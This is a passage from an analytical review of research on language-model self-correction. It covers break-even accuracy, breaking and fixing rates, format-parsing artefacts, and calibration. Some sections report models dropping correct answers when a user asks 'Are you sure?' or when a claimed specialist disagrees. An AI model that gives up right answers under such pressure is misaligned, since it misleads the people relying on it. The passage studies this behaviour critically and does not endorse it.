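| *Self-Refine* | 59.5% | 54.1% | 6 | 4,000 |
| SETS | 68.5% | 59.6% | 87 | 48,000 |

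*Self-Refine* beat voting over 100 plans by almost ten points on trip planning, with six calls and about an eighth of the output. The voting score varied a good deal between runs, but an advantage with so much less output is hard to dismiss. These figures exclude the text the model has to read, which is longer when it checks a plan.

The comparison also partly addresses the concern about weak first prompts. The prompt for the first plan already contained the counting rule, solved trips and a request to list the constraints, and the voting method used the same prompt. The check added a test of each constraint against a finished plan.

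Much of the benefit came from that testing alone. Without any rewriting, voting only among plans the model had approved scored 10.7 points higher on trip planning than voting among all of them. Letting the model rewrite rejected plans, as SETS does, added about eight more points. But when Gemini saw all 100 plans together and had to pick the best, it did worse than its average first plan. It could check a plan against a list of constraints but couldn't choose well among so many plans, so a poor result from one form of checking is weak evidence about another.

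The advantage over voting does not hold everywhere. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, *Self-Refine* scored 23.3% and voting 32.2%.

It also depends on the budget when the model reasons at length before answering. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in its reasoning mode, the scores at equal numbers of output tokens were:

| Task | Voting, 100,000 tokens | SETS, 100,000 tokens | Voting, 1 million tokens | SETS, 1 million tokens |
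|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 53.1% | 57.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Meetings | 62.7% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

Voting had nearly caught up with SETS on trip planning at the larger budget, but SETS stayed about ten points ahead on meeting planning. Without the reasoning mode, SETS reached only 64.6% on trip planning at the larger budget, so self-correction did not replace the need for a model that reasons well on its own.

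### Opposite results from Gemini 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy on trips when Zheng and colleagues asked it to correct itself, and gained 11 points in two rounds when Chen and colleagues did. Rivalry between research groups doesn't explain this, since Xinyun Chen co-wrote both papers. The experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
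| Rule for counting travel days | Not stated | Stated in the task |
| Solved trips in the checking prompt | None | Included |
| What the check consists of | Name an error, if there is one | List and test every constraint, then give a verdict |
| When the model writes out a plan again | Every time | Only after rejecting one |
| Form of the plan | Free text | Separate fields for city, arrival, departure and length of stay |

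The counting rule is probably the most important of these. Without it, Gemini objected to a shared travel day in the example Zheng and colleagues print. When the instructions stated the rule, Gemini rejected only about 3% of its correct plans.

Chen and colleagues also used a newer release of the model, 002, which came out in September 2024, three months after Zheng and colleagues had published their results. When they tried the older release, 001, self-correction raised its accuracy little or even lowered it, so better instructions did not produce the gain by themselves. The newer release seems to have been better at checking its work, or at acting on what it found.

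The older release might have avoided most of its losses with a careful prompt, and a careless prompt might have hurt the newer release too. Running both releases with both prompts would show how much the release and the prompt each contributed. Neither paper does this, but together their results make it hard to treat the fall in the trip-planning experiment as a fixed property of Gemini 1.5 Pro, let alone of stronger models in general.

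## The arithmetic of repaired and spoiled answers

Better instructions and a newer release seem to have turned Gemini 1.5 Pro's losses on trip planning into gains. Neither explains why a stronger model would lose more than a weaker one given the same prompt. The stronger model may lose more because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and then receives a self-correction prompt. It breaks 5% of its right answers (40) and fixes 15% of its wrong ones (30), so accuracy falls by one percentage point even though the fixing rate is three times the breaking rate. If the model had started with 600 right answers, the same rates would have broken 30 and fixed 60, raising accuracy by three points.

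For the general case, let *a* be the first accuracy, *b* the breaking rate and *f* the fixing rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, and the model fixes a share *f* of them. Right answers make up *a*, and the model breaks a share *b* of them. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*

Accuracy stays level when the two terms are equal. Solving for *a* gives:

break-even accuracy = *f* / (*f* + *b*)

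Revision lowers accuracy for a model that starts above this level and raises it for one that starts below. In the example, the level is 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%.

The same condition shows how much better a model must be at fixing than at breaking:

| First accuracy | Fixing rate needed to break even | Highest breaking rate that fixing every error could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to the breaking rate | 100% |
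| 75% | 3 times the breaking rate | 33% |
| 90% | 9 times the breaking rate | 11% |
| 95% | 19 times the breaking rate | 5% |

Yang and colleagues published an equivalent formula in December 2024. They write the accuracy after revision as *a* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*, and subtracting *a* gives the change. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the break-even condition and credits Liu and Meng with deriving it independently. Zhang points out that the condition matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. The condition also fits the results in *MatSciBench*, where the loss was largest on easy questions.

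The formula holds exactly for any set of answers marked before and after revision. Using it to predict a model's accuracy on other questions assumes that the two rates stay the same, and they may not. Reitich tested this on generated arithmetic problems, with a model that solved each problem again after reading another model's solution. Predictions from one pair of rates for all difficulty levels missed the final accuracy on a single level by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points.

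### Two models with the same break-even accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured both rates for 11 models on six tests, with a self-correction prompt that simply asked the question again. These are their GSM8K results for four pairs of related models, with the break-even accuracy calculated from the two rates:

| Model | First accuracy | Breaking rate | Fixing rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
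|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 88% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88% | −1.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84% | +7.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 2.7% | 48.1% | 95% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 96% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 99% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 58% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 82.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 80% | −0.1 |

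GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 6.3 points of accuracy from the answers it fixed and lost 3.6 from those it spoiled. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.5 points and lost 3.0. It spoiled a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its accuracy still fell because it started above the level, near 88% for both models, at which gains and losses are equal.

Swapping the two models' first accuracies reverses the sign of both results, which shows how much the starting point matters. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had started from GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy and kept its own rates of repairing and spoiling answers, it would have lost 2.0 points. GPT-4 Turbo, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81.3%, would have gained 1.9 points. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that each model's rates would stay the same at a different starting accuracy.

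The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo's loss is not very strong. The two GPT models each answered a sample of 500 questions three times, so GPT-4 Turbo's fixing rate is based on about 96 wrong answers, and its net loss is about 22 answers out of 1,500.

Yang and colleagues also propose a score meant to remove the effect of first accuracy, but it doesn't fully do so. The score places the revised accuracy between a lower and an upper limit that depend on the first accuracy, and 50% means no change. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59% and GPT-4 Turbo 38%. A model with GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates of repairing and spoiling answers but GPT-4 Turbo's first accuracy would score 34%, so two models that revise in the same way can get very different scores.

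On the other five tests, the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, in that order, were:

| Test | First accuracy | Breaking rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.3%, 84.3% | 10.4%, 11.6% | 66%, 81% | +0.3, −2.0 |
| BoolQ | 68.5%, 80.5% | 24.3%, 12.2% | 71%, 77% | +1.8, −1.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 79.9%, 85.0% | 13.3%, 18.3% | 72%, 74% | −3.7, −7.6 |
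| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.9%, 79.1% | 5.8%, 3.3% | 74%, 89% | +1.8, +2.8 |
| HumanEval | 64.4%, 82.5% | 8.5%, 4.2% | 71%, 87% | +1.9, +1.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the higher break-even accuracy on all five, yet it lost accuracy on three of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo on only one.

The best support for over-confidence in revisions comes from CommonSenseQA, where GPT-4 Turbo spoiled a clearly larger share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. It also repaired a larger share of its wrong answers, 52.9% against 34.4%, so it changed answers of both kinds more readily. If it had started from GPT-3.5 Turbo's first accuracy, it would have lost about 4.0 points, close to the 3.7 that GPT-3.5 Turbo lost. Most of its extra loss therefore comes from having had more right answers to spoil.

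### Stronger models that gain or lose less

High initial accuracy makes a gain harder but not impossible. Llama3-70B gained two points on GSM8K from 90.7%, because it fixed almost half of its errors. Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% and still gained slightly, because it spoiled only about one right answer in a thousand. Llama3-70B fixed a larger share of its errors than Llama3-8B and spoiled a smaller share of its right answers, but it gained five points less because it had only a third as many errors to fix.

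Across the four pairs of models and all six tests, the stronger model spoiled a smaller share of its right answers in 16 of 24 comparisons, a larger share in seven, and the same share in one. Four of those seven come from the DeepSeek pair, whose smaller model hardly changed its answers on those tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate the weaker models' rates, but the count gives little support to the idea that stronger models generally spoil a larger share of their right answers.

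Zhang's results on BoolQ run directly against that idea. Among the four general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the losses shrank as first accuracy rose:

| Model | First accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.9% | +0.2 |

Across all 28 models on that test, the median loss was 0.8 points in the weaker half and 0.15 in the stronger half. The stronger models had more right answers to spoil, but that must have mattered less here than differences in how the models revised. The runs did not all use the same procedure, which may explain part of the pattern.

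Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, found the opposite pattern when they put models under pressure. Their models answered yes/no questions in medicine, science and law with the evidence provided. Tang and Lin then told the model that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed. Because each question had only two possible answers, any change either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Comparing how often a model changed its wrong answers with how often it changed its right ones therefore shows how selective its changes were.

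Accuracy fell for all five main models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, changed wrong answers four to six times as often as right ones, close to the ratio they needed to break even. The commercial models, apart from Claude Opus 4.8, had ratios of only 1.1 to 2.9 but needed roughly 5 to 9. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more accuracy than the small models, mainly because they were less selective about which answers they changed.

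In a variant where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini fixed 70.0% of its errors, but its accuracy still fell 19.7 points because 91.8% of its first answers were right and it abandoned 27.7% of those. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model whose accuracy did not fall when the specialist disagreed without giving an argument, and it hardly changed any answers. The objection comes from outside the model, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, but the results show that a more capable model can be less selective than a weaker one about which answers it changes, and that having more right answers to lose doesn't always fully explain a bigger loss.

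### What the formula implies for trip planning

The trip-planning paper gives no breaking rates, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose each model breaks half of its right plans and fixes none of its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 then loses 3.7 of its 7.3 percentage points of accuracy, GPT-4 loses 15.6 of its 31.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro loses 17.4 of its 34.8. All three lose the same share of their accuracy, so GPT-4 loses more points than GPT-3.5 only because it started with more right plans.

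This explains the difference between the models better than it explains why they all lost accuracy. A strong model can lose accuracy in mathematics because it has few errors left to fix, but in trip planning even Gemini had got about two thirds of the plans wrong. GPT-3.5 could have made up for breaking all its right plans by fixing 8% of its wrong ones. Since its accuracy fell, it must have broken right plans at more than 12 times the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. For GPT-4, the ratio must have been more than two. Repairs under that prompt were evidently rare or poor, as one would expect if the models didn't know how to count travel days.

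Comparing proportional losses would be fairer than comparing percentage points, but the stronger model could lose a larger share of its accuracy even if both models revised in exactly the same way. Suppose both spoil half of their correct plans and fix just 1% of their wrong ones. GPT-3.5 then loses 37% of its initial accuracy and GPT-4 loses 48%, because GPT-3.5 has many more wrong plans to fix for each correct one.

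Only the share of correct plans that each model broke could distinguish this account from over-confidence. If GPT-4 broke about the same share as GPT-3.5, the fact that it had more correct plans to break would be enough to explain its larger loss. If it broke a clearly larger share, its revisions must have been worse in some way, possibly because it was over-confident or because it consistently treated shared travel days as errors.

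Totals before and after revision sometimes limit the possible breaking rate. Reitich applies this to the 2023 GSM8K experiment, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones, a breaking rate of 4% to 9%. The possible range is much wider for trip plans, because so many were wrong. If GPT-4 had fallen by ten percentage points from 31.1%, its breaking rate could have been anywhere from 32%, if it repaired no wrong plans, to 100%, if it repaired many.

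### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to fix

A stronger model can end up above its break-even accuracy by getting more answers right. A lower fixing rate can also put it above that point, and its rate may be lower because the errors it still makes are the difficult ones. Under what Li calls the error depth hypothesis, weak models make shallow slips, such as a wrong multiplication, that they can catch on a second look, while strong models mostly go wrong by misunderstanding the problem.

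Li's results on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, with 95% confidence intervals for one attempt at correction, were:

| Model | First accuracy | Errors fixed in one attempt | Errors fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 5 of 30, or 16.7% (6–35%) | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168, or 26.8% (20–34%) | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148, or 29.1% (22–37%) | 60.8% |

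The interval for DeepSeek's one-attempt rate is wide and overlaps both others. The three-round results are stronger evidence, because a gap between 20% and more than 60% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper describes the three-round measure as the highest correction rate reached over the rounds, so it may count a right answer that a later round would have spoiled.

The evidence that DeepSeek's errors were deeper is weak. Each model labelled its own errors as mistakes in calculation, in logic or in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation and DeepSeek only 22%, but a model that has misunderstood a problem is a poor judge of whether it did. DeepSeek's percentages also don't fit its 30 errors. It labelled 44% as set-up, 33% as logic and 22% as calculation, which matches four, three and two errors out of nine but no division of 30.

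Other results in the paper complicate the hypothesis. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29%, so it probably made many of its repairs by solving the problem again without finding the mistake. When Li gave each model a hint naming the step that the model had identified as faulty, the fixing rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku but rose to 26.7% for DeepSeek, although the abstract says that such hints hurt all the models. With hints, DeepSeek, the strongest model, had the highest fixing rate, though that rate is again based on 30 errors.

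In the larger set of results from Yang and colleagues, stronger models did not generally fix a smaller share of their errors. Across 24 comparisons between the stronger and weaker models of a pair, the stronger model fixed a larger share in 14 and a smaller share in ten. The stronger Llama3 model did better on five of six tests, while the weaker Qwen2.5 model did better on five. A strong model can also be the best at fixing errors in using software tools when it receives detailed feedback on them. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark that tests this, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, more than any other model, though OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

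Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns only the repair of wrong answers. Li tested only wrong solutions, so the experiment could not measure a breaking rate. A low fixing rate can shrink a gain or fail to offset damage, but it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also matters little when errors are few. At DeepSeek's initial accuracy, raising its fixing rate from 16.7% to GPT-3.5's 26.8% would add 0.6 percentage points to its final accuracy. The fixing rate would matter more in trip planning, where most first plans were wrong.

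### Changes of content and changes of format

All of these rates depend on a program being able to read the model's answers. The program normally marks an answer wrong if it can't read it. If the first answer is unreadable and the revised one is readable and correct, the model appears to have fixed an error, though its first answer may have been right. If a correct first answer is followed by an unreadable one, the model appears to have spoiled it.

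Chen and colleagues, in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts that add up exactly to the total:

1. The change among questions where the program could read both answers, which they call the content margin.
2. The gain from correct revised answers that replaced unreadable ones.
3. The loss from correct first answers that gave way to unreadable ones.

They applied this to 29 combinations of model and test, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, but only 0.7 points of it came from the content margin. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable to the program, the format parts were typically larger than the content part.

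The wording of the prompts could even turn a loss into a gain. The original prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied out instead of filling in, and they invited long revisions that ran out of space before reaching an answer. The team then replaced the placeholder with a worked example, asked for shorter revisions and allowed more space. For three of the eight combinations tested both ways, the changes in points were:

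| Model and test | Original prompts: total | Of which format | Repaired prompts: total | Of which format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |

In the first two rows, almost the whole swing comes from answer format. In the third, the original prompts also caused a loss of about nine points, separate from any problem reading the answers.

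A model might fix its format and change its answer in the same reply. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing reasoning and asked for the final answer again, allowing only valid options or digits. In the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content margin. On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Some real improvement may therefore remain, or the extra request may itself have helped.

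Real changes for the worse appeared mostly in the smallest models. In five of six combinations, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers, with a net loss each time. On the same tests, the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed at most about 3%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models were over-confident, although the comparison covers only four models from one family. The larger models did change more of their answers on trivia questions, where they gained slightly.

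The team also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, on five combinations. Accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points, and the content margin was zero every time. But the program could not read between 22% and 49% of the first answers, so these runs are better evidence of how badly a format problem can distort a score than of how large models revise.

None of these tests involved planning, but the trip-planning experiment could have had the same problem, because its scoring program also needed answers in a fixed form. If the program had been unable to read a fifth of every model's revised plans, each model would have lost a fifth of the correct plans it had kept. The strongest model would again have lost the most points, even if it had changed none of its plans.

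## Measurements of confidence and of willingness to change an answer

Breaking and fixing rates count how often a model changes its answers, but they don't explain why it does so. Zheng and colleagues blamed over-confidence for the larger losses of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in trip planning. Huang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 changed fewer answers than GPT-3.5 because it was more confident. So confidence causes changes in one explanation and prevents them in the other. Both can be true, because a model can be confident about at least three different things:

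| What the model trusts | In the Helsinki example | What high trust leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Its first answer | The 14-day itinerary works | The model keeps its answers, right or wrong, so both the breaking rate and the fixing rate are low |
| A supposed error | The stays add up to one day too many | The model changes the answer, which can help only if something really is wrong |
| Its repair | A day less in Helsinki and in Florence solves the problem | The model hands in the new answer without checking it |

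Huang and colleagues were referring to a model's trust in its first answer. The trip-planning explanation instead requires that the model put too much trust in the error it thinks it found, in its repair, or in both. Evidence that models overrate their first answers therefore doesn't support this explanation. If anything, it counts against it, because a model that overrates its first plan would be expected to leave the plan unchanged.

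### Doubting an answer and knowing a better one

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence in its first answer separately from its confidence in an error it thought it had found. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and reported its confidence in each answer. It was then given each question again with its own answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and answered a second time. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

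Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of those it had approved, so whether it made a change depended largely on its verdict. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether it had rejected or approved the old one.

The researchers scored each measure of confidence on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The strength of the verdict scored 0.91 at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would change, but only 0.53 at predicting which of those changes would succeed. Gemma's stated confidence in its first answer scored 0.52 at predicting success. A classifier that read the model's internal activity just after the first answer scored 0.61, and the same method scored 0.77 on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The internal activity of these models therefore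 contains some information about whether a change will succeed that their stated confidence doesn't convey.

This distinction matters for trip planning, where GPT-4 got 69% of its first plans wrong. It was reasonable to suspect an error in any given plan, but it would have been unreasonable to trust the particular error GPT-4 named or the new plan it wrote. Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask Gemma how sure it was of its second answers, so even their experiment doesn't measure how much a model trusts its new answer.

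### Too much trust in first answers

An earlier experiment tested how models weigh their own answers against another model's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then gave the tested model another model's answer and accuracy, and let it change its choice. The researchers invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions, they also hid the tested model's first answer from it. They measured confidence using the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the two options, rather than its stated confidence.

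When Gemma 3 12B was shown its own answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer in 2,000 questions at each accuracy setting. Its confidence was also 21 percentage points too high on average, although it had received no new information since the first prompt.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should drop to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its own answer, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take the model's confidence to 37%, and it would switch. Gemma even switched when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which is no better than a coin flip on a question with two options. It abandoned most answers in which its confidence was below 77%.

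The other models showed the same two tendencies, but neither grew steadily with strength:

| Model | Accuracy of first answers | Excess confidence, own answer visible, no advice | Answers changed after opposing advice, own answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 21 points | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 14 points | 39% |
| GPT-4o (harder questions) | 78% | 14 points | 84% |
| o1-preview (harder questions) | 78% | Not measured | 36% |

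GPT-4o scored 93% on the original questions, so it is clearly stronger than the Gemma models at this task, and it changed its answer after an objection twice as often as they did. But the reasoning model o1-preview did so least often. Kumaran and colleagues measured how much models trusted their first answers and how they reacted to outside objections. None of the models had to find an error, so the results can't show how much a model trusts its own report of one.

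The preference for a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a similar effect of attribution in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six open models a four-option multiple-choice question with one option given as the answer, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Then they asked how likely that answer was to be right.

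Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared in the model's reply. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers tested all four options this way, so the models can't have chosen most of the answers that the prompt presented as theirs, and the placement alone raised their confidence. Average confidence across the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one option could be right.

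Favouring its own answers is another way for a model to trust its first answer, and stronger models don't clearly do this more. The six models form three pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model. Each pair was compared using three ways of asking, and the larger model favoured its own answers less in six of the nine comparisons. When the researchers measured confidence directly from the answer probabilities, the larger model of each pair also had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

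Both experiments raise a doubt about the trip-planning result. Zheng and colleagues put the plan into a new prompt as a proposed solution. A model may have less confidence in a plan presented this way than in one from its own earlier reply, and so be more likely to rewrite it. If so, their experiment is more like reviewing someone else's plan than self-correction in a conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this on the trip-planning task.

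Models can favour their own errors even when nothing in the prompt shows who made them. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images from five collections, then judged answers in a fresh conversation. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model also judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those odds, a judge that would accept half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

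The judge probably misread the image in the same way twice. When models solved the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Bias toward its own answers can't be the reason, because the judge wasn't told whose answer it was evaluating.

Jin and colleagues recorded the models' verdicts on their answers but no probabilities. Approving an answer is still a form of trust in it, and the main harm of that trust is that models fix few of their wrong answers. Over five rounds of self-correction, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their wrong answers, depending on the collection, and at least two thirds of the wrong answers were still wrong and approved at the end.

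Most of the over-confidence that researchers have measured is therefore the kind that stops a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Something else must explain why models so often make that change when asked to check their answers.

### Requests that imply an error

One possible reason models change their answers is the request itself. People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they are happy with. A model trained on human conversation, and then trained to satisfy its users, may treat the question as a sign that its answer is wrong and supply another, even if it has no particular confidence in the new one. The trip-planning prompt suggested an error more strongly than that question does, because it included the heading "ERROR IDENTIFIED".

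Yang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording on Llama3-8B. Their baseline prompt only repeated the question. In a "confidence" prompt, they told the model that its answer was likely to be correct and asked it to refine the answer. A "critique" prompt was "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again."

| Test | Prompt | Breaking rate | Fixing rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
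|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Question repeated | 8.3% | 44.9% | +7.1 |
| GSM8K | Confidence | 6.5% | 32.9% | +4.9 |
| GSM8K | Critique | 22.3% | 47.9% | −1.9 |
| MMLU | Question repeated | 5.1% | 13.1% | +1.8 |
| MMLU | Confidence | 1.0% | 2.0% | +0.1 |
| MMLU | Critique | 28.9% | 36.0% | −4.4 |
| BoolQ | Question repeated | 14.0% | 29.8% | +2.5 |
| BoolQ | Confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | +0.9 |
| BoolQ | Critique | 45.4% | 62.3% | −4.8 |

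(The paper prints a fixing rate of 26.0% for the critique prompt on MMLU, but the increase and the average it reports both imply 36.0%. The accuracy changes for the confidence and critique prompts follow from the two rates and the model's first accuracy.)

Averaged over the three tests, the critique prompt raised the fixing rate by 19.4 points but cut the share of right answers that the model kept by 23.1 points. The confidence prompt lowered the fixing rate by 14.7 points and raised the share of right answers kept by 5.3 points. On all three tests, asking "Are you sure?" turned a gain in accuracy into a loss. The model was the same each time, so a fall in accuracy after self-correction can come from two sentences in the prompt.

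Worked examples had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues put four examples of self-correction in the prompt. When more of them showed a right answer being kept after review, Llama kept more of its right answers and fixed fewer of its wrong ones. It seems to learn from the prompt how often to change an answer.

Zhang tested five instructions on 11 open models, starting each time from the same first answers to BoolQ. The instructions ranged from a firm one to keep the answer unless the passage explicitly contradicted it to one to switch if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. As the push to switch grew stronger, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. But average accuracy fell under all five instructions, and it fell least under a neutral request to double-check. If the models had simply obeyed, accuracy would have fallen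 least under the firm instruction to keep the answer, so obedience can't fully explain the losses. The differences between instructions may be small, though, and Zhang reports no margins of error for them.

For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang also recorded the probability of the right answer before and after the review. This probability often fell, which politeness toward a sceptical user wouldn't by itself explain.

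### Wavering answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models to reconsider the same yes/no question over ten rounds. GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. It behaved as if each request were a reason to reverse its last answer. Over-confidence in revisions does not explain this well, because an over-confident model would switch once and then keep the new answer.

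The researchers then examined three Llama models with a tuned lens, a tool that converts the activity at each layer of a model into a predicted answer. The predicted answer flipped between layers with an average frequency of 14.1% during self-correction, compared with 8.3% while the models were producing their first answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal effects of "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." in Llama-3-8B. On a distance measure where 0 means identical, the two prompts were 0.019 apart, while "Are you sure?" was 0.107 away from the activity behind the first answer. They conclude that the mild question acts much like a flat denial. The result is suggestive, but the comparison lacks an obvious control. Both prompts follow an answer and request another, and perhaps any follow-up would have a similar effect. A prompt such as "You are right. Please repeat your answer."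 would have tested this.

In a more convincing test, on the outputs, the researchers deleted parts of the conversation and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. The self-correction prompt was more often the most influential part when a model abandoned a right answer, while the original question tended to matter more when it kept one. So they repeated the question at the end of the self-correction prompt. The breaking rate on BoolQ fell from 11.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, from 34.0% to 23.1% for GPT-3.5, and from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the question adds no new evidence about the answer, so part of the damage must have come from how the request was laid out.

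If models have a general readiness to change answers, the same internal signal should be present when a model abandons a right answer and when it corrects a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested this on three models with at most 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained only on wrong answers, to predict which ones a model would correct under pushback, also predicted to some extent which right answers it would abandon. Its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, so the two behaviours overlap only partly. This result comes from replies that the researchers had cut short, and reply length strongly affected whether pushback led a model to cave in or to correct itself.

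### The trip-planning pattern in household tasks

The paper on wavering answers also has the closest match to the trip-planning result, this time with breaking rates. The models controlled a simulated household robot in 134 tasks, such as putting two pillows on a sofa. After each attempt, the model reviewed the record, wrote a new plan, and tried again.

| Model | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Loss in points | Successes that became failures |
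|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 7.5% | 5.2 | 13 of 17 (76.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 14.2% | 20.9 | 36 of 47 (76.6%) |
| o1-mini | 9.7% | 1.5% | 8.2 | 12 of 13 (92.3%) |

GPT-4o lost four times as many points as GPT-3.5 entirely because it started with more successes. Both models turned the same share of their successes into failures, and GPT-4o corrected a slightly larger share of its failures, about 9% against 5%.

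Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the advanced models' worse results here to human-like biases such as overthinking. They found that o1-mini's failed attempts contained about three times as many "think" steps as its successful ones. However, only o1-mini has a clearly higher breaking rate, and that rate is based on just 13 successes.

A high breaking rate doesn't show that a model believed its first answers were wrong, because a model can also turn a right answer wrong by redoing the task or polishing the result. In one example printed in the paper, the review correctly states that the first attempt succeeded. The second attempt fails because the model tries to put the first pillow on the sofa before walking over to it, and later tries to pick up the second one from across the room. In another, the question is about the first name of a casino owner. The review describes the answer "Lester"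 as correct but suggests a more complete answer, and the model replaces it with the man's full name, which doesn't answer the question.

The yes/no questions gave mixed results on whether stronger models lose more right answers. GPT-3.5 changed 34.0% of its right answers to wrong ones, GPT-4o 11.3% and o1-preview 13.2%, which is the opposite of what the over-confidence explanation predicts. Among the Llama models, however, the newer and more accurate Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.8% of its right answers, while the older Llama-2-7B changed only 26.5%. This is one of the few comparisons in which the better model is clearly worse at keeping right answers. But the published figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B also changed about two thirds of its wrong answers. Since it changed most of its answers, right or wrong, it looks more compliant or unsure than over-confident.

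### What a direct test would need

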